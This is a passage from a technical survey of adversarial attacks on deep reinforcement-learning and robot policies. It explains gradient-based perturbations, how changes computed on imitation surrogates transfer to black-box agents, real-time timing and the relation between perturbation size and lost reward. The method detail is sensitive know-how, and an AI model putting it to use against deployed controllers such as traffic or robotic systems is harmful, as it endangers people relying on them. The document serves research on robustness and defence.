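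Ten steps of ε/10 is a common setting. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) used it against PPO agents, and *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) makes it the default in a software library for testing attacks and defences. Ten such steps from the clean observation can't exceed an l-infinity budget of ε, so the projection changes nothing, and a pixel's change reaches ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

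Saleh and colleagues took ten steps, each 15% of the budget. With a budget of ten fake cars per lane, each step could add 1.5 cars, and the projection capped the total at ten from the seventh step. The projection also removed any negative change, because their attacker could add fake cars but not hide real ones. The attack usually ended with both queues at the maximum, the same result as always reporting the longest permitted queue.

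More steps do not always make an attack stronger. Mohan and colleagues attacked agents playing LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, using the agents' own gradients. They averaged the return over a range of budgets and divided it by the return without an attack. For a DQN agent, the ratio was 0.79 with one step and 0.85 with multi-step PGD, so the single step did more damage. For a soft actor-critic agent, which chooses continuous actions, it was 0.97 with one step and 0.59 with PGD. Part of the explanation may be that the loss measures how unlikely the preferred action has become, not how much the replacement action reduces the reward.

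Continuous actions also call for a different loss. The usual choice is the squared difference between the action on the clean observation and the action on the altered one, often after drawing both at random from the policy. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that one sampled action is a poor guide, because the agent can often choose a neighbouring action that works just as well. They instead maximise

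−ln ∫ √(π(a|x*) π(a|x)) da,

where π(a|x) and π(a|x*) are the policy's probability densities for action a on the clean and altered observations. This quantity, the Bhattacharyya distance, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Its gradient is also zero at the clean observation, so the attack has to start from a slightly randomised input.

Duan and colleagues compared attacks on simulated cars in three navigation tasks, again with access to the agents' gradients. In the goal-reaching task, the average reward was 26.0 without an attack, 23.1 after a single step, 24.6 after 50 steps of PGD and 20.1 after 50 steps with their loss. Changing what the attack maximised helped more than repeating the step, and 50-step PGD reduced the reward less than the single step did in all three tasks.

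### Adding momentum

When the gradient changes direction from step to step, PGD can undo its own progress. The momentum variant that Inkawhich and colleagues tested keeps a running total,

g_{t+1} = μg_t + ∇ₓJ/‖∇ₓJ‖₁,

and uses g_{t+1} in place of the latest gradient. Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient is 0.003 at the first two steps and −0.001 at the third. PGD would reverse direction at the third step. With μ = 0.9, the running total is still about 0.004, so the pixel keeps moving the same way. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a refinement from 2020 that calculates the gradient at the point to which the accumulated momentum would carry the observation.

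When Duan and colleagues used the target's own gradients, a 50-step attack with momentum lowered the reward more than PGD did in all three tasks. Inkawhich and colleagues computed perturbations on surrogates instead and found momentum unimpressive compared with a single step, possibly because repeated steps overfit the surrogate.

### Fitting the calculation to a running agent

If the attacker can alter only the newest frame, only 7,056 of the 28,224 gradient entries are usable. Under an l2 budget, the attacker has to discard the rest before normalising, or part of the budget goes to frames the attacker can't change. The older frames still affect the gradient, so the surrogate should receive them as the agent did, including any earlier perturbations.

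The perturbed observation must also be valid. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a pixel at 0.99 can rise by only 0.01 even if the budget allows 0.03, and a black pixel cannot get darker. The attacker clips the values to this range, which can leave the perturbation smaller than the budget.

Some methods are too slow to use while an agent is playing. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the output, and it needs a very large number of iterations to work well. Zhao and colleagues considered even an offline evaluation of it infeasible, because a single game can contain thousands of decisions, while a study of image classifiers may test a thousand images. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists both this attack and gradient estimation by querying the target as too slow for real-time use. The basic form of that estimate takes two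 queries per input value, or 14,112 for one Pong frame. A surrogate provides the whole gradient in one backward pass, without querying the target.

Tekgul and colleagues timed the single-step attack on Pong at 1.3 milliseconds against a DQN agent and 2.1 against PPO and A2C agents, with about 16 milliseconds available before the next frame. These timings imply that ten steps would take about 13 milliseconds for the DQN agent, which is just fast enough, and 21 for the others, which is too slow. Faster hardware would allow more steps, and a larger surrogate would allow fewer. Saleh and colleagues' traffic controller makes a decision every ten seconds, which leaves enough time for ten steps.

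An attacker can also compute the perturbation in advance. One of Tekgul and colleagues' attacks averages the gradients over a set of recorded frames, multiplies the sign of the average by ε, and adds the result to every later observation. Computing this perturbation took about five seconds for the DQN agent, but adding it to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. Another of their attacks uses the same perturbation for every frame in the stack, so the attacker can add it to each new frame as it arrives, without modifying the agent's memory. They computed these perturbations from a copy of the target's weights, but the same calculation works with a surrogate's gradients.

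## Why a change computed on the surrogate also works on the target

The attacker computes a perturbation from the surrogate's gradient alone. Whether it also changes the target agent's action depends largely on how closely that gradient aligns with the target's. When an observation has thousands of inputs, the perturbation will still affect the target much more than random noise of the same size, even if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

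### The effect of a small step

Suppose the target prefers "down" and its second choice is to stand still. The margin, m, is the gap between the two scores. Let g_T be the gradient of the second score minus the first, taken with respect to the target's observation, and let g_S be the same gradient on the surrogate. An l2 step of size r along the surrogate's gradient is the perturbation η = r g_S/‖g_S‖. If the target's scores change linearly over this distance, the step narrows the target's margin by

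g_T · η = r ‖g_T‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The action flips once this amount exceeds the margin, so the attacker needs a budget of more than

m / (‖g_T‖ cos θ).

A white-box attacker can step along the target's gradient g_T itself, so the cosine is 1. An attacker whose surrogate gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with g_T needs twice the white-box attacker's budget. If the cosine is negative, the step widens the margin and makes the agent more likely to keep its action. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a surrogate can be much more or less confident than the target and still be useful.

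In the four-input example from the previous section, the surrogate's gradient had the direction (−0.4, 0.2, −0.4, 0.8). Suppose the target's gradient is (−1, 2, 0, 2), which has a length of 3. The cosine of the angle between them is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 1.6)/3 = 0.8. With a budget of 0.05, a perturbation along the surrogate's direction narrows the target's margin by 0.05 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.12. A white-box attack, which follows the target's own gradient, narrows it by 0.15. Both attacks flip the action if the margin is 0.10, but only the white-box attack does if it is 0.14.

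### Why a small cosine is enough

We can judge whether a cosine is large by comparing it with that of a random direction. In a d-dimensional input, the squared cosines between g_T and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so their average is 1/d. A random direction therefore typically has a cosine with g_T of magnitude about 1/√d, with either sign equally likely.

A Pong frame has 7,056 pixels, so √d is 84 and the typical random cosine is 0.012. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, the two are 84 degrees apart. A change along the surrogate's gradient still narrows the margin about 8.4 times as much as a typical random change of the same l2 size that also narrows it.

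Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the target's gradient has length 1. The white-box attacker needs a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.05, the attacker with this surrogate needs a norm of 0.5, and random noise needs a norm of about 4.2. Spread evenly over the frame, the surrogate's perturbation changes each pixel by 0.006, and the random noise changes each pixel by 0.05.

The same reasoning applies to an l-infinity budget, where only the sign of each gradient entry matters. Suppose all the target's gradient entries are the same size and the surrogate gets the sign right for 55 per cent of the pixels. Then 55 per cent of the changes help the attack and 45 per cent work against it, so the attack has a tenth of the white-box effect.

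Many different surrogates can be useful against one target. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proves that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α or more with a given gradient. For α = 0.1 the limit is 100, so a hundred surrogates could have gradients perpendicular to one another and still all work on the same agent.

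*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different image classifiers were almost orthogonal, yet perturbations designed only to cause some error still transferred between them. The linear account may help explain this puzzling result. The two are consistent if the cosines between the gradients were small but well above the level expected for random directions.

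### Where the approximation breaks down

Over a longer step, the target's gradient changes as units in its network switch on or off. The exact change in the margin depends on the target's average gradient along the path, not on its gradient at the start. The surrogate's and target's gradients can match well at the clean observation and diverge before the action flips, or they can differ at first and match later in the step.

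Clipping pixels to their valid range also changes the perturbation's direction. The formula covers only a single decision, and the surrogate may match the target less closely as the attack pushes the agent into situations missing from the log.

Repeated steps can overfit the surrogate because they follow the curvature of its loss, which may differ from the target's. Inkawhich and colleagues, whose momentum attack did no better than a single-step attack, suggest two possible reasons for the mismatch. Surrogates trained on a different task, such as predicting the next frame, have a different loss function from the target. Retrained agents share the target's loss function, but each agent learns from the experience its own actions produce, so two agents may end up with differently shaped decision boundaries.

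### Why different models share weaknesses

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives three factors that affect transfer between classifiers. The linear formula includes two of them, the size of the target's input gradients and their alignment with the surrogate's. The third is how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. A complex model can have an irregular loss surface with peaks that would disappear if it trained on another sample. An attacker who climbs one of these peaks finds a perturbation that works only on the surrogate. Simpler surrogates tend to have more stable losses, and attacks computed on them usually transferred better in the paper's experiments, which covered handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

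They also recommend using the whole perturbation budget, because a change that only just flips the surrogate's decision may be too small to flip the decision of a target whose boundary is slightly farther away.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the decision boundaries of two models tend to be. For neural networks that classify handwritten digits, the surrogate's boundary was an average l2 distance of 1.64 from the input along the adversarial direction. The distance to another network's boundary differed from this by 0.32 on average. A perturbation about 20 per cent larger than the minimum needed to cross the surrogate's boundary would therefore typically cross both (calculated from their figures).

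They also looked for several perpendicular perturbations that worked on the same image. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44 fooled the surrogate, and 25 of those also fooled the target. With two convolutional networks, which are closer to those in Atari agents, the averages were 15 and 2. The l2 budget was 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.18. That is far larger than the budgets in most Atari experiments, so the counts show that shared directions exist, but not how many would work at a Pong attacker's budget.

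Some of the shared directions come from the data. If two classes have different average inputs, then under fairly general conditions, moving an input along the difference between those averages will fool any accurate linear classifier. Tramèr and colleagues found that this can fool more complex models too. But they also altered the digit images so that adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. Two models can therefore be accurate and easy to attack without sharing weaknesses.

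More recent tests on image models suggest that an attacker should match the surrogate's training to the target's. *RobustBlack* (2024) measured the cosine between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 images. Targets trained to resist attacks aligned better with surrogates trained the same way than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Such surrogates weakened attacks on ordinary targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relationship between a surrogate's own robustness and how well its perturbations transferred. But it compared only one model from each tenth of a ranking, and correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 across so few models don't rule out a moderate effect.

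An attacker who doesn't know what the target is like can use several surrogates. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that diverse surrogates reduce the mismatch with an unknown target. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies this to object detectors. It builds the set one model at a time, always adding the one whose gradients least resemble those of the models already chosen. An attacker with a single log of an agent's behaviour could similarly train imitation models with different architectures on it.

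High transfer rates can also be misleading. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that a favourable choice of surrogate can produce them under a permissive test. It also finds that when a surrogate is sensitive to too many pixels, the attack uses part of its perturbation budget on pixels that the target smooths over or ignores.

### Which surrogates transfer best

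Inkawhich and colleagues' 2019 study is still the broadest comparison of surrogate types for reinforcement-learning agents. They tested three kinds of surrogate trained only on recordings: an imitation model, a value predictor trained on frames and rewards, and a next-frame predictor trained on frames alone. Their benchmark was an agent retrained in the target's environment with the target's algorithm. They perturbed every observation at five budgets and averaged the return over ten episodes. Random noise alone could hurt ordinary agents, so they trained all the targets to withstand it.

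The imitation model did about as well as the retrained agent in all four games, even though its architecture differed from the target's. The value predictor generally needed a larger budget for the same effect. The next-frame predictor usually did worst, but in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, it roughly matched the imitation model and the retrained agent.

The researchers attribute the exception to what moves on the screen. In Breakout, the ball is the only thing that moves outside the agent's control, and its path is predictable, so a network that predicts the next frame must predict what the agent will do. It must also predict how the opponent's paddle moves in Pong and how the fish move in Seaquest. Their saliency maps fit this explanation. In Seaquest, the next-frame predictor responded to everything that moved, while the value predictor responded less to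 the agent's submarine and more to nearby objects that could bring rewards.

The researchers attribute the value predictor's weakness to the difficulty of estimating an exact value from sparse, irregular rewards. How they calculated the attack may also have contributed. They set the label slightly above the surrogate's own output, so increasing the error lowers that output and makes the situation look less valuable. If the perturbation lowers the value of every action equally, the agent's choice stays the same.

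Transfer does not require the surrogate and target to have similar decision boundaries, which was researchers' main explanation before this experiment. Perturbations computed on a next-frame predictor harmed the agents, even though the predictor outputs an image and has no boundary between "up" and "down". In the linear account, too, the attack needs only a direction in the input that affects the target's scores, and a network trained on a related task can provide one.

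The surrogate's architecture seems to matter less than its training, although the evidence is limited. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* found in its TORCS test that, with either architecture, surrogates trained to imitate the target did more damage than retrained agents. But the two architectures were similar, with identical convolutional layers and an extra fully connected layer of 128 units in one of them. In the Atari games, the networks differed only in their number of filters. A target with a very different design, such as a transformer, would be a harder test.

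### Shorter recordings

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* measured how the length of the log affected transfer in CartPole. At each step, the attacker looked for a perturbation that flipped the surrogate's action, using the fast gradient method with a step of 0.01. If there was one, the attacker showed the altered observation to the target and counted a success if the target's action changed too. These are the average numbers of successes per 500-step episode, over 100 episodes:

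| Observations in the log | DQN target | A2C target | PPO2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

With the longest log, the attacker changed the target's action at about a third of the steps. With the shortest, the rate fell to 15 per cent for PPO2, 4 per cent for A2C and less than 1 per cent for DQN (calculated from the table). According to the paper, a longer log brings the surrogate's training data closer to the target's.

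The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A low count can mean that the perturbations did not transfer or that few of them changed the surrogate's action, and the table does not separate the two. Each combination of target and log length also had only one surrogate, so the difference between 3 and 75 may partly reflect chance in training. All of the surrogates had also trained in a copy of the environment.

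CartPole is also an unusual test of transfer because it has only four inputs. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.5 with the target's gradient, so even a poor surrogate can give a useful direction. In a Pong frame, the typical cosine is 0.012, so an attacker has much more to gain from a good surrogate.

### How much of the damage carries over

He, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* that an attack can lose anywhere from a moderate share to almost all of its effect when it is transferred from the surrogate to the target. They tested gradient attacks and their own method, AAT, in the Atari games with an l2 budget of 1.5. AAT is a transformer that reads recent observations, actions and perturbations and outputs the next perturbation. It trains on 40,000 episodes of earlier attacks, with extra weight on the perturbations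 that appear to reduce the return most.

In the black-box tests, every method worked through a substitute agent. The substitutes were retrained, not imitated. The attacker could use the unattacked environment and trained agents there with A2C or two other actor-critic methods, ACER and ACKTR. The paper describes no step that fits a substitute to the target's recorded actions. These were the average returns in Breakout over ten runs:

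| Target | No attack | Fast gradient, white-box | Fast gradient, black-box | AAT, white-box | AAT, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 | 7 | 28 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 120 | 8 | 20 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 128 | 6 | 22 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 130 | 7 | 20 |

The fast gradient attack removed 90 per cent of the DQN target's return when it used the target's own gradients and 67 per cent when it used a substitute's, about three-quarters as much (calculated from the table). In Chopper Command, a helicopter shooting game, the substitute's gradients did only about half as much damage to the DQN agent as the agent's own.

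In Pong, the attack hardly transferred from the surrogate to the target. The target, a DQN agent, averaged 19.8 points without an attack and −20.3 when the attacker used the agent's own gradients. It still averaged 18.4 when the attacker used the gradients of an A2C surrogate instead.

He and colleagues say such losses occur because the substitute's gradients do not match the target's decisions and because the perturbations overfit the substitute. Overfitting may be especially relevant because they mention, in a passage about running times, that their fast gradient attack takes several steps. If so, a single-step attack might have transferred better. The substitutes also differed from the targets in architecture, unlike the surrogates in Huang and colleagues' 2017 tests.

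An imitation model might have lost less, since its training depends on the target's actions. In Inkawhich and colleagues' experiment, Pong was one of the games in which an imitation model with a different architecture came close to a retrained agent. But the two studies used different targets and attacks, so comparing them does not settle the question.

AAT lost much less of its effect in transfer. Using a substitute, it lowered the DQN agent's return in Pong to −18.3, close to its white-box result of −21.0. The Pong substitute was therefore useful despite its unhelpful gradients. AAT needs more preparation, but He and colleagues found that data from one substitute worked about as well as data from two or three. Adding more substitutes mostly lengthened the training.

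### Transfer between cloned robot policies

A test on robots shows that an attack can transfer well from one policy to another but poorly in reverse. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked policies trained by behaviour cloning, which learn by copying human demonstrations. These policies are not reinforcement-learning agents, because they never train on a reward, but they also choose actions from images, and the attack is similar.

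For each policy, the researchers computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every camera image. They summed the gradients of the policy's training loss over the demonstrations, moved each pixel in the direction of the sum's sign, and repeated this while keeping the pattern within an l-infinity bound of 0.0625. They then added the pattern to the input of policies trained with other algorithms.

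The five algorithms turn images into actions in different ways. Vanilla behaviour cloning predicts an action directly. LSTM-GMM adds a memory and a choice between several likely actions. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores candidate actions and picks the best. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action sequence. VQ-BET uses a transformer to predict codes that stand for short sequences of actions.

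In one task, the robot had to move a drinks can from one bin to another. The table gives the success rate of each target except IBC, which was left out because it almost always failed even without an attack.

| Source of the pattern | Vanilla | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 72% | 83% | 99% | 93% |
| Vanilla | 2% | 48% | 31% | 91% |
| LSTM-GMM | 24% | 48% | 61% | 83% |
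| IBC | 47% | 57% | 88% | 84% |
| Diffusion Policy | 1% | 11% | 0% | 50% |
| VQ-BET | 46% | 52% | 50% | 30% |

When the source and target algorithms are the same, the pattern came from a separately trained policy, so these entries are transfer results too. Patterns from Diffusion Policy did the most damage to every target except VQ-BET, which was most vulnerable to patterns from its own algorithm.

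In a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, a pattern computed on Diffusion Policy reduced the vanilla policy's success rate to 4 per cent, compared with 64 per cent under random noise. A pattern computed on the vanilla policy left Diffusion Policy at 93 per cent, compared with 96 per cent under noise. The angle between the two policies' gradients is the same whichever one the attacker starts from, so alignment alone is unlikely to explain this difference. The length of the target's gradient and the size of its margin can explain it, because a policy that reacts strongly to small changes, or has little room for error, can fail under a pattern that a steadier policy tolerates.

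Patterns transferred poorly in the easiest task, lifting a cube. Four of the five targets did about as well under other algorithms' patterns as under random noise. The exception was LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95 per cent without an attack to 11 per cent under the IBC pattern. Kalra and colleagues report this as an 88 per cent reduction, but random noise alone lowered the rate to 41 per cent.

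All five algorithms used the same type of image-processing network, ResNet-18, which may have made transfer easier. The researchers do not establish whether the shared weaknesses come from this network, the loss functions or the task itself.

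## How perturbation size relates to lost reward

A perturbation lowers the target agent's reward only if it changes an action and the new action turns out worse. Doubling the l2 norm therefore rarely doubles the reward loss. The return can stay almost constant while perturbations are small, fall steeply over a narrow range of sizes, and level off once the agent is playing about as badly as possible.

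### From size to action flips

Every observation has a threshold, the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the agent's action. For an attacker who follows a surrogate's gradient, the threshold is approximately m / (‖g_T‖ cos θ), by the linear estimate from the previous section. An attack flips the actions whose thresholds lie below its budget. Suppose five steps have thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0. A budget of 0.2 flips one action and a budget of 0.6 flips four, but raising the budget from 0.6 to 1.0 flips no additional actions.

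Schott and colleagues distinguish between searching for the smallest perturbation that changes an output and searching for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size limit. In experiments on agents, researchers usually set such a limit and measure the drop in return.

The action flips that a small perturbation can cause tend to lose little reward. In a value-based agent, the margin m is the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, which is also the agent's own estimate of the reward it would lose by taking the second-best action. If the Q-values are 0.70 and 0.69, a flip loses about 0.01 of a point. If they are 0.70 and 0.10, it loses about 0.6, but the attacker has to close a gap 60 times as wide. The relationship isn't exact, because the perturbation needed for a flip also depends on the gradient, so some flips that lose a lot of reward need only a small perturbation.

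Some action flips don't reduce the reward. Kos and Song (2017) point out in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that the six actions in Atari Pong have only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. Swapping one "up" action for the other counts as a flip, but the paddle moves as before.

Kos and Song also mapped which action their agent chose as they perturbed a single frame along the attack direction and a random perpendicular direction. The map was fragmented, even after they merged duplicate actions. A larger step in the same direction can bring the original action back, so a single threshold per frame is a simplification.

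### From flips to lost points

A Pong agent can recover from a wrong move if it has time. Suppose the last ten steps before the ball arrives decide whether the agent reaches it, and the agent misses if the attacker flips at least four of those ten actions. If every action has the same, independent chance of flipping, the results are:

| Actions flipped | Chance of losing the point | Average final score |
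|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | +21 |
| 20% | 12% | +18 |
| 30% | 35% | +10 |
| 40% | 62% | −8 |
| 50% | 83% | −17 |
| 70% | 99% | −21 |

The scores assume that the agent would otherwise win every point. Flipping one action in ten barely lowers the score. Raising the share of flipped actions from 20 to 50 per cent turns a clear win into a clear defeat, and beyond that the score can fall only a little further.

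Real flips are not independent. A wrong move leaves the paddle in an unfamiliar place, where the agent may act badly even on a clean frame and needs more correct moves to recover. These compounding errors make reward drop more steeply. Q-values understate their effect because they are calculated assuming good play from the next step onwards, but the attacker has no reason to stop after one step.

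Kos and Song showed how much the timing of the altered frames matters. They attacked a Pong agent trained with A3C, using its own gradients and an l-infinity budget of 0.001. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, did little harm. Perturbing about 120 frames at moments when the agent's value estimate was high did far more harm. When they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and also applied it to the frames in between, the attack worked as well as one recomputed for every frame. In the first attack, the nine clean frames between perturbations had probably given the agent time to recover.

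Zhao and colleagues found that a single altered frame can change the agent's behaviour for some time, often with little effect on its score. In their "time-bomb" attack, they perturbed one frame and checked whether the agent's action changed up to nine steps later. The l-infinity bound was 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range. In Pong, PGD perturbations changed the A2C agent's action in 50 to 76 per cent of attempts, depending on the delay. For an agent trained with Rainbow, a DQN with several later improvements, the rate was 62 per cent at the altered frame but only 6 to 28 per cent afterwards. The later changes are also weak evidence of precise control, because once a game takes a different course, many of the actions will differ anyway.

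### The lowest possible return

The curve levels off partly because the return has a minimum, which in Pong is −21. An attack's design can raise that minimum. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker has to record some history before the first perturbation, and the agent collects reward in the meantime. In CartPole, where each step earns one point, the agent earns about 50 points while the attacker records a 50-step history (calculated from their settings).

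Inkawhich and colleagues mark the return of a randomly acting agent on their graphs. This is a useful reference point, but an attacked agent can do worse. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states, in which the attacker always shows the agent a state where a different action would be best. A policy that is optimal without an attack then collects no reward, while an agent that ignores its observations and acts at random still collects some.

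Reward can also fall to its minimum at a very small perturbation size. In the same paper, a DQN agent that won every Pong game 21–0 lost every game 0–21 under a ten-step PGD attack that used the agent's own gradients. The attack's l-infinity budget was 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

### Curves measured through a surrogate

Zhao and colleagues plotted the agents' return against the l2 norm of perturbations computed on their history-based imitation models. The CartPole graphs show attacks on agents trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow, but the captions of the Pong and Space Invaders graphs name only DQN. Each curve shows the mean of 20 runs, with error bars of one standard deviation.

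A perturbation with an l2 norm of about 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, but the norm had to reach at least 4.0 before the attack affected the Space Invaders agent. The researchers do not isolate the reason for this fivefold difference. The rules of the games may contribute, because a Pong agent loses a point whenever it misses the ball, while a Space Invaders agent can keep scoring after many poor moves. The two agents may also differ in their margins and gradients.

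Results varied widely between runs of the same attack. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the agent's situation when the attack begins, since an agent far from any hazard is harder to make fail. 0.8 and 4.0 are therefore rough levels for particular agents, and another agent trained on the same game could have a different level.

### Comparing l2 norms between studies

An l2 norm grows with the number of values it covers. Dividing it by √d, where d is that number, gives the average change per value (strictly, the root mean square). If brightness runs from 0 to 1, multiplying the result by 255 converts it to 8-bit brightness levels:

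average change in levels = 255 × ‖η‖₂ / √d.

The table applies this formula to several perturbations. The last two rows convert l-infinity budgets, assuming the attack changes every value by the full amount. The rows for Zhao and colleagues assume their curves use the same 0-to-1 scale as their example image. All the conversions are calculated from the papers' figures.

| Perturbation | l2 norm | Values covered | Average change, in levels |
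|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Pong | 0.8 | 7,056 | 2.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Space Invaders | 4.0 | 7,056 | 12.1 |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, example image from Pong | 2.4 | 28,224 | 3.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, ε = 0.001 | 0.17 | 28,224 | 0.26 |
| Kos and Song, ε = 0.001 | 0.042 | 1,764 | 0.26 |

The last two perturbations change each pixel by the same amount, but Huang and colleagues' has four times the norm of Kos and Song's because it covers a stack of four larger frames instead of a single frame of 42 by 42 pixels. Inkawhich and colleagues' perturbation has three times the norm of the one that defeated Zhao and colleagues' Pong agent, but its average change per pixel is only 1.5 times as large.

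Several other details affect the figure:

- **Scale.** A norm of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 204 on a scale from 0 to 255.
- **Frame stacks.** If an attacker changes each new frame by 0.8, the stack of four frames carries a total perturbation of 0.8 × √4 = 1.6.
- **Time.** Some studies set a budget for each step and others for the whole episode. A hundred frames changed by 0.8 each add up to an l2 norm of 8.
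- **Units.** A CartPole observation combines a position, an angle and two speeds, so its l2 norm adds quantities in different units. In their robot simulations, Zhang and colleagues measured perturbations on normalised observations, which reduces this problem.

An l-infinity budget does not determine the l2 norm. Tekgul and colleagues compared attacks with the same l-infinity budget of 0.01 and found that their universal perturbations were smaller overall than those of the fast gradient method. Against the DQN agent in Pong, the fast gradient perturbation left patches of the frame unchanged because the gradient there was zero.

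Even after conversion, the perturbation sizes can't be used to rank the agents by robustness. In Huang and colleagues' white-box tests, an l-infinity budget of 0.001 often cut the return by at least half. The average change was about a tenth of that in Zhao and colleagues' Pong attack, but Huang and colleagues used the target's own gradients and could alter all four frames.

### Whether random noise does as much damage

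An attacker can add random noise without a recording, a surrogate or gradients. If noise of the same size as the crafted perturbation reduces reward just as much, the recording, surrogate and gradients are unnecessary.

Kos and Song found in 2017 that the fast gradient method could damage a Pong agent's performance with much smaller perturbations than random noise required. For the noise, they added a random amount between 0 and β to every pixel of the agent's input. Noise with β up to 0.02 had little effect, while noise with β of 0.05 or more did severe damage. In l2 terms, the agent tolerated noise with a norm of about 0.49 but was vulnerable to a fast gradient perturbation with a norm of 0.042 (calculated from their settings). Because the noise only added brightness, it was partly a uniform brightening of the screen. The test covered one game and one training algorithm, and the attacker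 had full access to the agent.

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion using perturbations from a surrogate. In CartPole, fast gradient and PGD perturbations flipped more actions than Gaussian noise with the same l2 norm, for all three training algorithms. But they reduced the return barely more than noise did, both in CartPole and in the Atari games. Zhao and colleagues call this advantage marginal in the preprint, and in the published version they also write that the gradient attacks are "no more efficient" than noise at reducing rewards. They criticise earlier work for omitting the noise baseline.

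With 20 runs and such wide error bars, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the attacks. Assuming 20 independent runs per attack and equal standard deviations, the mean returns must differ by about 0.6 standard deviations before a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

CartPole is also a game in which noise should do well. It has only four inputs, so even an attack using a perfect gradient should need about half the norm that noise needs. In Pong, by the earlier estimate, an attack using a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 to the target's should need only about an eighth of the norm that noise needs. Zhao and colleagues saw no such advantage, which suggests that their surrogate's gradients were poor, that noise harms agents in ways the linear account leaves out, or both.

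Inkawhich and colleagues found that small uniform noise alone significantly reduced the returns of ordinary DQN and PPO agents. They suggest that the agents had overfitted, because Atari frames lack the noise, obstructions and lighting changes found in natural images. They then trained new agents with noise added to the observations, which made the agents more robust without significantly lowering their returns on clean frames. Perturbations computed on surrogates still greatly reduced these agents' returns.

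The two 2019 results are compatible. If slight noise is enough to make an ordinary agent fail, a good gradient may add little to the reward loss. If the agent has been trained to tolerate noise, the attacker has to find a harmful direction. Zhao and colleagues' design can show whether a surrogate is worth using against ordinary agents, but it doesn't test whether one would help against hardened agents. Inkawhich and colleagues' design shows that a surrogate's gradients can do more than disturb the image, though an attacker may not need them against an ordinary agent. Comparing noise and gradient perturbations at equal l2 norms on both kinds of agent would connect the two results.

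Ordinary agents also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Zhao and colleagues' DQN agent failed in Pong at an average change of about 0.0095 per pixel, while Kos and Song's A3C agent tolerated noise averaging 0.0115. Both figures are calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The image sizes and training algorithms were different, so the cause is unclear.

Later baselines favour calculated perturbations more often, though not always. Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO agents that controlled simulated robots. One attack changed the agent's action as much as possible, and another looked for actions with a low estimated value. Both used the agent's own network. These are average returns over 50 episodes, with the same l-infinity budget for every attack on a given robot:

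| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Low-value actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

Noise did little harm to any of the three agents. For Hopper and Humanoid, changing the action as much as possible was far more effective. For Walker2d it was no better than noise, although aiming for low-value actions removed about 80 per cent of the return. Even with full access to an agent, an attacker can change its actions a great deal without reducing its return much. He et al. attribute this weakness to the fact that gradient attacks are calculated only for the current step, without taking the attacker's long-term goal into account.

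Calculated patterns also worked better than noise in Kalra and colleagues' drinks-can task, one of the 2025 experiments described earlier. In another, Chen and colleagues' attacks on teams, larger amounts of noise worked almost as well as the trained attack.

### An upper limit on the lost reward

Experiments measure the damage done by particular attacks, and a stronger attack might do more. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on lost reward that holds for any attack within a given budget. They model the attack as a State-Adversarial Markov Decision Process. In each state s, the attacker may replace the agent's observation with any ŝ from a permitted set B(s), while the game continues from s. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) expresses an l2 budget of ε by defining B(s) as every observation within an l2 distance of ε from s.

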